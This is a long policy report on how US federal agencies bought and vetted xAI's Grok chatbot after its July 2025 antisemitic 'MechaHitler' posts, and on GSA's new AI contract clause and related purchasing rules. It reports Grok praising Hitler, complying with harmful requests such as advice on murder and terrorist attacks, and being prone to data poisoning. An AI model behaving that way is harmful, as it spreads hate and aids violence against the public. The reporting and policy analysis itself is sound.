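In early July 2025 Grok, which answers questions on Musk's social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted conspiracy theories about people with Jewish surnames. Its developer, xAI, temporarily took it offline, according to PolitiFact. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reports that someone had apparently added an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. xAI apologised and blamed an update to its code. The posts were a malfunction as well as offensive, since a small change had made the model behave in a way xAI then disowned.

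The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, had been preparing to offer Grok to agencies. Its staff met xAI's representatives on 4 June. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reports that a reseller's website carried an xAI service agreement marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". The deal fell through after the antisemitic posts. The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract* relays a Wired report that traced the collapse through emails between GSA and several developers. Two of Wired's sources believed that the posts were the reason. They may be right, but Musk's clash with President Trump that summer could equally have stalled the deal.

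On 14 July, days after the posts, xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received similar contracts. A former Pentagon contracting official said that xAI's award "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months, according to *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Officials had presumably drafted the contract before the posts appeared, so they may never have considered them, but they did not postpone it afterwards.

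### How GSA tested Grok

In August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a platform where federal employees could try several companies' models. An official told FedScoop that GSA would be a "curator of sorts", deciding which models to include. GSA left Grok out at launch, but said that a model's absence was not a final decision and that it was treating all companies equally.

Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the procedure that month. A safety team runs sets of test questions on a "family" of models, such as Grok 3 and Grok 4 together. It takes the scores to a safety board, which judges whether the models behave well enough. The team also red-teams the models, deliberately trying to make them misbehave.

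The safety team worked with data scientists from GSA's Office of the Chief Data Officer to investigate a known fault in Grok. They tried to reproduce the July answers, looked for systematic bias and searched for the root cause. The team gave its results to that office, which decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. An unnamed GSA official described this process to FedScoop and said the agency was still monitoring the model and running safety benchmarks.

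GSA announced the sale on 25 September. Agencies could buy Grok 4 and a faster version for 42 cents per organisation until March 2027, and xAI would send engineers to help install them. GSA called this the lowest price and longest term so far in OneGov, its programme of government-wide discounts. The announcement did not mention the safety team's tests.

According to the official account, xAI lost a deal because of bad behaviour and got it back once testers had examined the model and were satisfied. If so, this was market discipline, and the delay would pass the remedy test because making the model safer ended it.

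An August email, sent about a month before GSA announced the deal, makes that account harder to accept. Its author, Josh Gruenbaum, heads the Federal Acquisition Service, the part of GSA that runs its contracts. He told staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH", meaning the White House. The schedule is GSA's catalogue of approved suppliers and prices. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes the email, which Wired obtained. The testers may still have reached their verdict independently, but their superiors had already decided that they wanted to sell Grok.

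The tests that the official described were also fairly narrow. They could show whether Grok was biased and whether it would repeat its July behaviour, but not whether it would help someone plan an attack. There was reason to check this, because Warren's office had quoted a journalist's finding from earlier in 2025 that Grok would "happily give you advice on how to commit murders and terrorist attacks". The benchmarks that GSA mentioned may have covered such requests, but the official did not say which ones it used.

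### The warnings inside the government

On 23 February 2026 Axios reported that the Pentagon and xAI had agreed to use Grok in classified systems. Four days later, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that officials in several agencies had warned against the model. Much of the article relies on unnamed people familiar with the reviews, but GSA and the Pentagon do not dispute those people's accounts in the statements it quotes.

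A GSA team studying AI had sent top officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The report found that the failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Unsafe compliance means doing what a user asks when the model should refuse, and an unguarded configuration is presumably one without the filters and instructions that a finished product adds to a model. The public chatbot has some of these protections, but an agency that connects the model directly to its own software has only those it adds itself.

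That distinction may explain how GSA could clear Grok 4 in September and circulate such a critical report within months. The clearance and the criticism could both be correct, because the clearance covered use within the safety team's guidelines and the criticism concerned the model without protections. But GSA was selling Grok to every federal agency, including small ones with nobody qualified to build those protections.

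GSA was more cautious on its own platform, USAi. Staff added xAI's logo to the website on managers' instructions. But although agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents, their employees could not try it on USAi, largely because of safety concerns.

The National Security Agency (NSA) had examined Grok earlier, in a classified review of several language models in November 2024. It found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude. The review deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. However, xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4 after the review, so the findings may not apply to the models the government bought.

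Other objections concerned xAI's methods, which a new model would not necessarily change. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office declined to pursue Grok. It was concerned that the sources of the training data were hard to trace, the safeguards were weak and the model did not follow federal standards for responsible AI. xAI had also done too little red-teaming, according to the Journal's sources.

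More recent reviewers said Grok was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated material corrupts the data a model depends on. Musk may have given outsiders a way to supply such material. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, he asked X users to help train Grok, and some responded with conspiracy theories and disinformation.

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, stepped down in mid-February 2026. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that he left partly because safety had become an afterthought in the department's push to expand AI. In memos to superiors, his team had questioned whether Grok met government standards. When the Journal contacted him, Johnson pointed to a LinkedIn post in which he praised his team and said they had faced "impossible situations".

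### Who could have stopped the purchase

Several offices examine a model before the government uses it, but they look for different things and have different powers.

| Office or process | What it examines | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| GSA's AI safety team and board | Bias, harmful answers, behaviour under red-teaming | Grok's inclusion on USAi |
| GSA's Federal Acquisition Service | Prices, terms and suppliers | Grok's listing in the catalogue |
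| NSA | Security, in classified reviews | Nothing directly, though its findings deterred some offices |
| The Pentagon's responsible AI team | Ethics and government standards | Nothing directly, though it could warn its superiors |
| Cloud security approval | How well a service protects data | Use with sensitive data |
| The agency that would use Grok | Whether it suits the work | That agency's own purchase |

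The staff who warned about Grok could not block its purchase. GSA's safety staff could test Grok and report on it, but Gruenbaum's service controlled the catalogue. When the Journal asked about the findings, Gruenbaum said that GSA had followed established procedures and would keep Grok on the schedule. He had passed on the White House's instruction the previous August. At the Pentagon, Johnson's team could write memos, but its superiors could proceed without answering them.

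Cloud security approval is mainly about protecting data from intruders, though it is easily mistaken for a judgement on the model. Civilian agencies use a programme called FedRAMP, and the Pentagon assigns Impact Levels according to how sensitive the data is. A service with excellent security could pass even if its model explains how to commit a murder.

Agencies can also begin using a model before they finish assessing it. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) describes a trial at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on the safety of nuclear weapons. Staff used Grok to answer questions, summarise material and draft documents. The Energy Department's inventory listed pre-deployment testing as still "in-progress". The laboratory may still drop Grok after testing, but by then staff will have relied on its answers for months.

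### Letters to the White House and the Pentagon

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules for agencies' use of AI, could have overridden GSA. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and its allies have asked OMB to do so three times. More than 30 organisations signed the first letter, in August 2025, arguing that Grok broke the administration's rule against ideological bias in government AI.

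The second letter, sent on 29 October, asked OMB to suspend Grok and withdraw it from agencies. In *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2025), J.B. Branch of Public Citizen also asked OMB to publish any safety tests behind GSA's decision and to say whether anyone had checked Grok against the rule on bias. The third letter was sent in February 2026, after Grok had generated sexualised images of real people, including children. It again had more than 30 signatories and urged the government to bar Grok from all federal systems, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*.

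Branch had some support from inside the administration. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that Grok's antisemitic answers were the kind of behaviour the rule was meant to prevent. GSA announced its deal with xAI the same month.

Emphasizing bias in the letters made tactical sense because the administration had already committed to neutral AI. But xAI could address that objection by making Grok's political answers more balanced, without making it less willing to help criminals.

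In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, Branch argues that OMB needs no new law to suspend Grok during a review, because existing guidance tells agencies to stop using AI systems when they cannot adequately reduce the risks. Branch expects critics to object that every language model has flaws and that singling out one is unfair, and replies that failures elsewhere do not excuse Grok's. That is true, but an agency choosing between models still needs to know which is worse. The NSA review and the later tests for data poisoning, which the Journal revealed after Branch wrote, are more useful here because they compared Grok with its competitors.

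OMB did not bar Grok. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked the Pentagon whether Musk had discussed the $200 million contract with officials while he was working for the government. In March 2026, Warren (2026) asked for a copy of the agreement on classified use and a summary of the GSA and NSA concerns. She also asked whether the Pentagon had made xAI address those concerns, whether it had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process, and what would prevent the model from leaking military secrets or contributing to targeting errors.

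In two brief public statements about Grok, the Pentagon did not address the test results. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, told the Journal in February that the department was "excited" to have xAI, which he called a national champion, and would soon add Grok to its main AI platform. In March the department said that it had "onboarded" Grok to classified systems but was not yet using it there, according to Claw Times, a website relaying a TechCrunch report.

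In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Warren (2026) complained that, despite earlier requests, the department had given Congress no details of its AI contracts except that they allowed all "lawful operational use". She asked for the full terms and an explanation of how the agreement xAI signed in February differed from newer ones.

### Grok in government since March 2026

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has expanded its use of Grok since the warnings became public. On 1 May it announced agreements with SpaceX, which by then included xAI, and seven other companies to deploy AI on classified networks. The U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the others as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and a start-up called Reflection. The department said that having several suppliers would prevent it from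 becoming dependent on one.

On 31 August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both had cleared Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon expected Grok to bring "immediate productivity gains", according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'*. Parnell had promised the addition "in the very near future" six months earlier, but ChatGPT arrived on the same day as Grok, so the delay was probably not a penalty for Grok's safety record.

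In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft that could lead to better testing. CAISI, the government's testing centre, had earlier compared DeepSeek with American models but left out Grok. It can now evaluate xAI's models before and after release, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, so the government was not singling out xAI for extra scrutiny. CAISI could provide an outside comparison of Grok with its rivals, but it does not decide what agencies buy.

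Civilian agencies have shown less interest in Grok than the Pentagon's announcements might suggest. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) examined the government's inventory of AI uses for 2025. Of more than 400 publicly identified uses that named a supplier, 234 involved OpenAI's technology, including Microsoft Copilot, 33 involved Google's and 26 involved Claude. Only three involved Grok, all limited trials at Livermore and the Election Assistance Commission. Two agencies said elsewhere in the records that employees used Grok for simple tasks such as first drafts and social media posts.

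The count probably understates Grok's appeal somewhat. GSA's offer began in late September 2025, so agencies had only about three months to adopt Grok that year. Copilot also benefits from being part of office software agencies already use. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon, and many entries do not name a supplier.

Still, later evidence supports the same conclusion. In April 2026 xAI lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because Grok had not met the department's requirements, according to a person familiar with the matter. The Department of Agriculture was sponsoring xAI's application for a higher level of FedRAMP approval, but three of its IT staff told Reuters they knew of no one there using Grok.

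xAI may since have gained a more visible role. In late September Musk shared a post saying that Grok was helping to power America.gov, a new government AI website, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026). The post did not establish how much of the site depends on Grok.

GSA has kept its terms with xAI unchanged and still lists Grok at 42 cents until March 2027. Its newer offers give agencies 50% off usage charges for ChatGPT until December 2028 and 40% off for Claude until January 2029. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reported the Claude discount in October, while the government was still in dispute with Anthropic over military use.

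USAi became a paid service in September, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). At a webinar the following month, a GSA official promoted the platform by saying that GSA handled most of the "boring" work for agencies, including buying and testing models. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) does not mention whether Grok is now on the platform. The expiry of xAI's offer in March gives GSA an opportunity to ask for better safeguards before renewing it.

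### Why the government bought Grok

Politics is the best-documented explanation for GSA's decision. In his email, Gruenbaum attributed the instruction to the White House, where Musk had worked for months as an adviser to Trump. Reuters reported that Musk's cost-cutting body, the Department of Government Efficiency, had told Homeland Security officials to use Grok even though their department had not approved it. Branch argues that when the government is lenient towards a politically connected company, other suppliers learn that influence can replace safety. Branch is not a neutral observer, since Public Citizen has campaigned against Grok throughout, but the email supports the argument.

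Favouritism does not fully explain the government's dealings with xAI. The company lost its first chance at a GSA deal when Trump and Musk were at odds, but the Pentagon awarded it a contract at about the same time. The Pentagon gave three of xAI's rivals the same opportunity, so if Musk used his influence, it could have secured xAI's place in the programme without being the reason the programme existed.

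Price explains even less. GSA charges 42 cents for Grok, and OpenAI was charging a dollar when the offer began, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) noted. A saving of 58 cents would not lead any agency to overlook a safety problem. A nominal price makes a product easier to try, and developers hope that agencies will come to depend on it and pay more later. But nearly all of Grok's competitors were making similar offers, and agencies mostly chose them.

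Contract terms probably mattered more at the Pentagon. xAI agreed to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, regardless of the company's own policy, and Anthropic refused. This gave xAI a clear advantage in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted a model for classified work without Anthropic's limits. A developer in that position is rewarded for setting fewer limits on its customer rather than for caution. But contract terms explain only the later agreements, because the Pentagon had already given both companies contracts in July 2025. By May 2026 it had seven other suppliers on similar terms and no longer needed xAI to avoid depending on Anthropic.

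Grok may also be useful because it is less restrained. The Journal reported that officials found it effective at imitating an adversary. This helps in war games, where a model that refuses to plan an attack would play an enemy commander poorly. That could justify giving Grok to a small team on an isolated network, but it does not explain why the Pentagon offered it to millions of people for everyday office work, where a tendency to comply with harmful requests has no obvious benefit.

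Many of those who could choose preferred other models to Grok. Gregory Allen, who worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy and is now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the Journal that he did not consider Grok and Claude equals in the capabilities the military needs. A Pentagon source told Reuters that staff at its research agency, DARPA, generally used Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's products, partly because Grok was "just not the best model out there". These buyers put pressure on xAI to make a better product, but a more capable Grok with the same weak safeguards might have satisfied them.

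The government's spending gave xAI little extra reason to improve safety. If a thousand federal organisations had accepted GSA's offer, xAI would have collected $420. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, but that was at most 2% of the $10 billion or more that xAI had recently raised from investors. The government's approval may be worth more to xAI than the government's money, because it can reassure companies deciding whether to buy Grok. GSA could have withheld that approval until xAI fixed the faults GSA staff had found, but it kept Grok in the catalogue.

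## What public contracts require of AI suppliers

GSA's safety staff could only report Grok's faults to their superiors. A contract has more force, because a supplier that breaks it can lose the sale and owe the buyer money. A new GSA contract clause for language models took effect on 19 October 2026. It lets the government test a supplier's model for safety and stop using it at any time, but most of its terms protect government data. Neither the clause nor the White House memos behind it require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

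### How a rule reaches the developer

A federal purchasing rule often starts as a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memo binds agencies, not companies, so agencies have to write its requirements into their contracts. Buyers at the General Services Administration (GSA) must follow the agency's standard contract text, and GSA can add wording that an executive order or OMB memo requires (GSA, 2026).

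The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a company with 200 employees that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company rents the underlying model from a large developer, on standard terms that it accepted by clicking a button. A rule about the model then has to pass through several stages:

1. The company accepts the clause in order to keep its place in GSA's catalogue.
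2. It vouches for its product, in the documents it gives the agency and, in effect, whenever it sends an invoice.
3. It writes the same duties into its own contract with the developer, which lawyers call flow-down.
4. The agency inspects the documents or tests the model.
5. If the model fails, the agency suspends the tool or terminates the contract.

The process is most likely to break down at flow-down, when a contractor must pass the government's terms on to the AI developer. A company with 200 employees is too small a customer to make a large developer renegotiate its terms. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association for firms that sell commercial products to the government, made this point in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*. It wrote that model suppliers generally don't disclose their models' internal workings or their testing methods, and that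 contractors cannot compel them to. A contractor may not know that the developer has updated the model. The contractor must then either promise something it cannot check or stop selling to the government, and the developer has no reason to change anything.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government under false pretences can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can bring these cases themselves, and they filed 1,297 in fiscal 2025. OMB has declared compliance with its neutrality rules "material to contract eligibility and payment", and the law firm Baker Botts thinks OMB chose those words to make such cases easier to win.

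However, the Act punishes only companies that knew of the falsehood or recklessly ignored it, so a seller that the developer misled has some defence. The breach also has to matter to the buyer. Baker Botts cites a case in which a court found a breach immaterial because the government had known about it and kept buying. An agency that keeps using a model after its own staff have reported faults may therefore weaken its legal as well as its bargaining position.

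Contract requirements reach an AI developer much more directly when it signs the contract itself, as xAI did when it sold Grok through GSA. The developer then cannot blame a reseller, and it can retrain the model to meet the requirements.

### The White House memos

OMB's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), tells agencies to prefer AI that suppliers develop and produce in the United States. Because this preference depends on where the AI is made, better safety tests would not help a French or Chinese developer meet it. The memo also tells agencies to prevent suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission, and to avoid depending on one supplier.

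The memo addresses safety mainly through a companion memo on high-impact uses, such as deciding who receives a benefit. An agency must test the system and assess its likely effects before using it for such purposes. These rules cover the agency's particular use, not other things the model might help someone do.

M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". It requires language models to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Suppliers must tell agencies which uses are inappropriate and give users a way to report bad answers. They must also provide a model, system or data card, which describes how the developer built and tested its product.

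Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that memo M-26-04 lets suppliers assess their own work. The memo doesn't set a minimum level of detail for the cards or require them to identify the sources of training data. According to Hickok, M-25-22 required independent evaluation, but M-26-04 does not mention it for language models. Users' complaints usually go to the supplier, which decides whether to act on them.

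A contract that only requires a model card may do little to improve a model. xAI released Grok 4 without a card. In the one it published later, xAI acknowledged deception, political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but Hickok found no meaningful detail about what the company had done to reduce them. The card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

M-26-04 is also less strict about existing contracts. Agencies need to change them only "to the extent practicable", and most of the leading developers already had contracts when OMB issued the memo. Kratsios, the science adviser, had told the Senate that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh". Six months later, Hickok, whose organisation had joined the campaign against Grok, saw no sign of such repercussions.

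### GSA's clause from March to October 2026

GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026. Under the draft, GSA's AI contracts would as standard have let the government use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system could not have refused a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and the clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms. At the time, the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing an any-lawful-use term.

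The draft also said that suppliers would not have to retrain their models, so refusals trained into a model could have stayed. Baker Botts points out that the filters, standing instructions and bans on particular uses around the model were more at risk. Yet GSA staff had reported that Grok was prone to comply with unsafe requests without such protections. The trade association asked GSA to exempt essential safeguards, such as those that stop a model from giving instructions for building weapons.

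The draft's ban on refusals could also conflict with its demand for truthful answers. Developers often make models decline questions they cannot answer reliably, so a supplier that removed those refusals to comply with the ban could breach the truthfulness requirement.

The March draft banned foreign AI systems altogether, including any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Few products could have met that standard. Baker Botts describes a typical system with an American model, training data labelled in Kenya, chips made in Taiwan and open-source code from laboratories around the world.

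After protests from suppliers, GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. In its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the agency asked for comments before taking any further action. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared the two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The revision removed the any-lawful-use licence and the ban on refusals. It would let the government use a model only for the work described in the contract, and only with its commercially available features.

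GSA also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize" the use of American-controlled models. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), these were models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate, free of foreign control. Minor foreign components were acceptable if they created no security or control risk.

The clause still took precedence over commercial terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that this precedence did not give a reseller any power over its model supplier. The reseller would have had to certify within 30 days whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign rules, information developers don't usually give their customers.

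GSA's March draft required suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to keep their models unbiased. The June draft was stricter, requiring them to "ensure" it. Both drafts made a supplier liable for the cost of removing its product if the government terminated the contract over bias, but neither attached the same liability to unsafe behaviour, such as a model helping with an attack.

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control. The chipmaker Nvidia objected to putting duties on developers who publish open models and never see government data. Both companies wanted responsibility for the model to fall on someone else, though they had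 a point about the limits of their control.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes GSA made before finalizing the text at the end of September. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and GSA has removed most of the wording about unbiased AI. Suppliers must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". If the government terminates a contract for cause, the supplier's liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order.

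Both earlier drafts let the government suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with the model's performance problems. The final clause lets the government suspend a model "at any time". This gives officials more power but may give developers less reason to improve, because they can no longer count on a repair to end the suspension.

The clause is in force, but GSA has not yet completed the formal process of making it a regulation. For now it is a class deviation, a policy that changes GSA's standard contract text and lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives 19 October as the effective date and 6 November as the date GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue contracts. Wiley reports that contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts.

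### Who answers for an open-weight model

The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The rule is sensible for privacy, because a developer that publishes its weights and never sees an agency's documents cannot leak them.

If an American contractor runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer has no duties under the clause. This is a poor rule for safety, because how a model responds to a harmful request depends largely on how the developer trained it. The contractor must report weakened safeguards and accept the government's tests. It can add filters or choose another model, but it cannot make the developer improve the original.

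The clause treats foreign models differently depending on how much their developers publish. A contractor need not pass down the foreign-control terms for a "fully open" model, whose developer has released its architecture, weights, code and training data. An open-weight model does not qualify if its developer keeps the training code and data private. Alibaba could remove one obstacle for Qwen by publishing all of this material, which would also help outsiders look for hidden weaknesses. Making Qwen better at refusing harmful requests would not remove that obstacle. Even if DeepSeek published as much, the separate order that removes its products from civilian agencies would still apply.

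The government has also paid less attention to open models outside its contracts. White House officials said in August 2026 that they would review only closed models for security risks, though Will notes that this could change as the technology advances.

### Purchasing rules in Europe, Britain and California

The European Union offers public buyers model contract clauses for AI, which experts revised in 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. The full version covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a benefit, and a lighter version covers other systems. The full version requires a supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, document how the system works, allow human oversight and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The buyer can also audit the supplier. The clauses are voluntary, so they bind a supplier only once they are in a signed contract.

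The clauses address safety more directly than GSA's, but they concern a particular system and its intended use, so they are better suited to a tool that ranks job applicants than to a general model that might help with a cyberattack. The EU covers those wider dangers in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for serious risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of human control. Developers must comply with the AI Act, but they can do so without signing the code.

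A public buyer could ask bidders for the safety reports they prepare under the code, but the code does not require buyers to do so. EU procurement law also limits buyers to criteria connected with the purchase. A ministry buying a model to assist its chemists could easily justify a question about chemical weapons, but a town buying a chatbot to answer questions about rubbish collection would find that harder.

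Britain relies mainly on advice to government departments. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) recommend that departments assess an AI system's likely effects before buying it, avoid systems whose workings nobody can explain, and keep testing after the purchase. A more recent government notice gives departments optional questions to ask bidders about how they use AI. Departments can make any of this a binding contract term, but the guidance does not require them to.

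California gives its departments firmer instructions. Its *GenAI Guidelines for Public Sector Procurement, Uses and Training* (2024), which followed an order from Governor Gavin Newsom, tell them to assess the risk of a generative AI system before they buy it. Suppliers have to disclose the generative AI in their products and complete a fact sheet about it. A separate state law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, whether or not they sell anything to the state.

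Baker Botts warned that GSA's March draft could conflict with European rules, because the AI Act requires safeguards on high-risk systems and GSA might have called those safeguards discretionary policies. A developer might then have needed separate products for the US and Europe. GSA removed that conflict when it dropped the draft's ban on refusals.

### How much of this concerns safety

The table sorts the main requirements by purpose. A dash means the instrument has no major requirement of that kind. The EU code shows what a buyer could ask for, although it is not a purchasing rule.

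| Instrument and status | Safety | Security | Privacy and data | Origin | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22, binds agencies | Testing for high-impact uses | Mostly left to existing rules | Limits on training with government data | Prefers American AI | – |
| M-26-04, binds agencies | Cards that describe risks | – | – | – | Truthful, nonpartisan answers |
| GSA draft of March 2026, never in force | Government tests and notice of weaker safeguards, but a ban on some refusals | Incident reports within 72 hours | Government owns its data, limits on human access | American AI only | "Commercial efforts" |
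| GSA draft of June 2026, never in force | Government tests and notice of safety concerns | Incident reports within 72 hours | Similar to March | "Maximize" American-controlled models | Must "ensure" compliance |
| GSA final clause, binds suppliers under covered contracts | Government tests and notice of weaker safeguards | Safeguards for data in the system | Limits on who may use government data | Foreign-control terms, looser for fully open models | "Reasonable efforts" at objectivity |
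| EU model clauses, voluntary | Risk management, human oversight, robustness | Cybersecurity | Rules on data quality | – | – |
| EU general-purpose AI code, voluntary | Tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control | Protection of model weights | – | – | – |
| UK guidelines, advisory | Impact assessment and continued testing | – | Advice on managing data | – | – |
| California guidelines, bind state departments | Risk assessment and supplier's fact sheet | Part of the risk assessment | Part of the risk assessment | – | – |

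By a rough and generous count, five of the 25 numbered provisions in GSA's March draft dealt at least partly with safety. The count excludes the definitions and a closing paragraph about individual orders. The five provisions covered human oversight, documentation of risks, detection of illegal content, notice of weaker safeguards and the government's right to test. The licence provision, which contained the ban on refusals, worked against safety.

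None of the 25 required a test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, or for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users to pursue a goal nobody intended. The two OMB memos and the European, British and Californian purchasing rules in the table do not expressly address these dangers either. A buyer could still cover them under broader terms. For example, GSA could use its right to test for safety to check for help with biological weapons or for deception.

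### Could purchasing make models safer?

One reason to try setting requirements through a standard clause is that a single change to it can affect far more purchases than a question from one department. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that GSA intended its clause for government-wide contracts, through which many agencies buy. According to Hickok, agencies had reported 2,133 uses of AI by the beginning of 2025, not counting the military or the intelligence services.

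The response to GSA's drafts also suggests that large suppliers care about standard contract terms. Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft all submitted comments, and GSA conceded several points. The companies objected mostly to legal duties and commercial costs, so their comments don't prove that the terms would have led them to improve their models.

Purchasing rules can also change quickly. GSA's clause took effect about seven and a half months after the first draft, without a new law from Congress. If a new danger appeared, GSA could add a test to its contracts without waiting for Congress to agree on how to regulate every developer.

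That speed creates legal risk. GSA initially allowed two weeks for comments on its March draft, while federal law generally requires 60 days for purchasing policies with significant effects outside an agency. GSA later extended the deadline and held a second round. Baker Botts thought the first process might have been open to challenge, and Palantir argued in August that GSA lacked the authority to make a government-wide rule on its own. GSA can also withdraw a class deviation as easily as it can issue one, so developers have less reason to invest in complying.

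Agencies may not have the expertise to enforce a safety clause. The government has acknowledged that GSA's USAi platform had no "guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers". Hickok interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, who agreed that AI needs independent evaluation before purchase. Most purchasing officers cannot test a model for biological weapons knowledge themselves. They could rely on CAISI's tests, but the GSA clause does not make a sale conditional on the results.

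The March draft let GSA keep its benchmarks secret. Secrecy stops developers from training a model to pass a particular test, but a developer that doesn't know why it failed may not know what to fix. The June draft partly addressed this by requiring the government to explain its findings before it terminated a contract over bias. A safety rule could also require the government to explain its findings, give examples of failures, and use new questions in the next test.

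Contract requirements also have less force when a supplier earns little from federal sales. Baker Botts observes that these sales are only a fraction of revenue for some AI companies, which may find it cheaper to leave GSA's catalogue than to comply. Companies told GSA in August that they might seek government contracts elsewhere. Nominal prices such as xAI's 42 cents add to the problem, because a developer charging them has almost no federal revenue to lose.

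The government could also use its buying power to make models less safe or more politically agreeable. GSA's first draft would have removed some of the limits suppliers set themselves, while claiming the right to test for safety. Suppliers and other critics got that provision removed, so public comment offered some protection. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said the final clause was better balanced but still left "a little bit of room" for officials to coerce a supplier. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could call any content they disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with its supplier.

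## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could kill without a person making the decision. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the case tests whether a government can use its buying power against a developer's own safety limits. One federal court has struck down most of the measures against the company, but another has let the Pentagon keep excluding it.

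### From a contract to a ban

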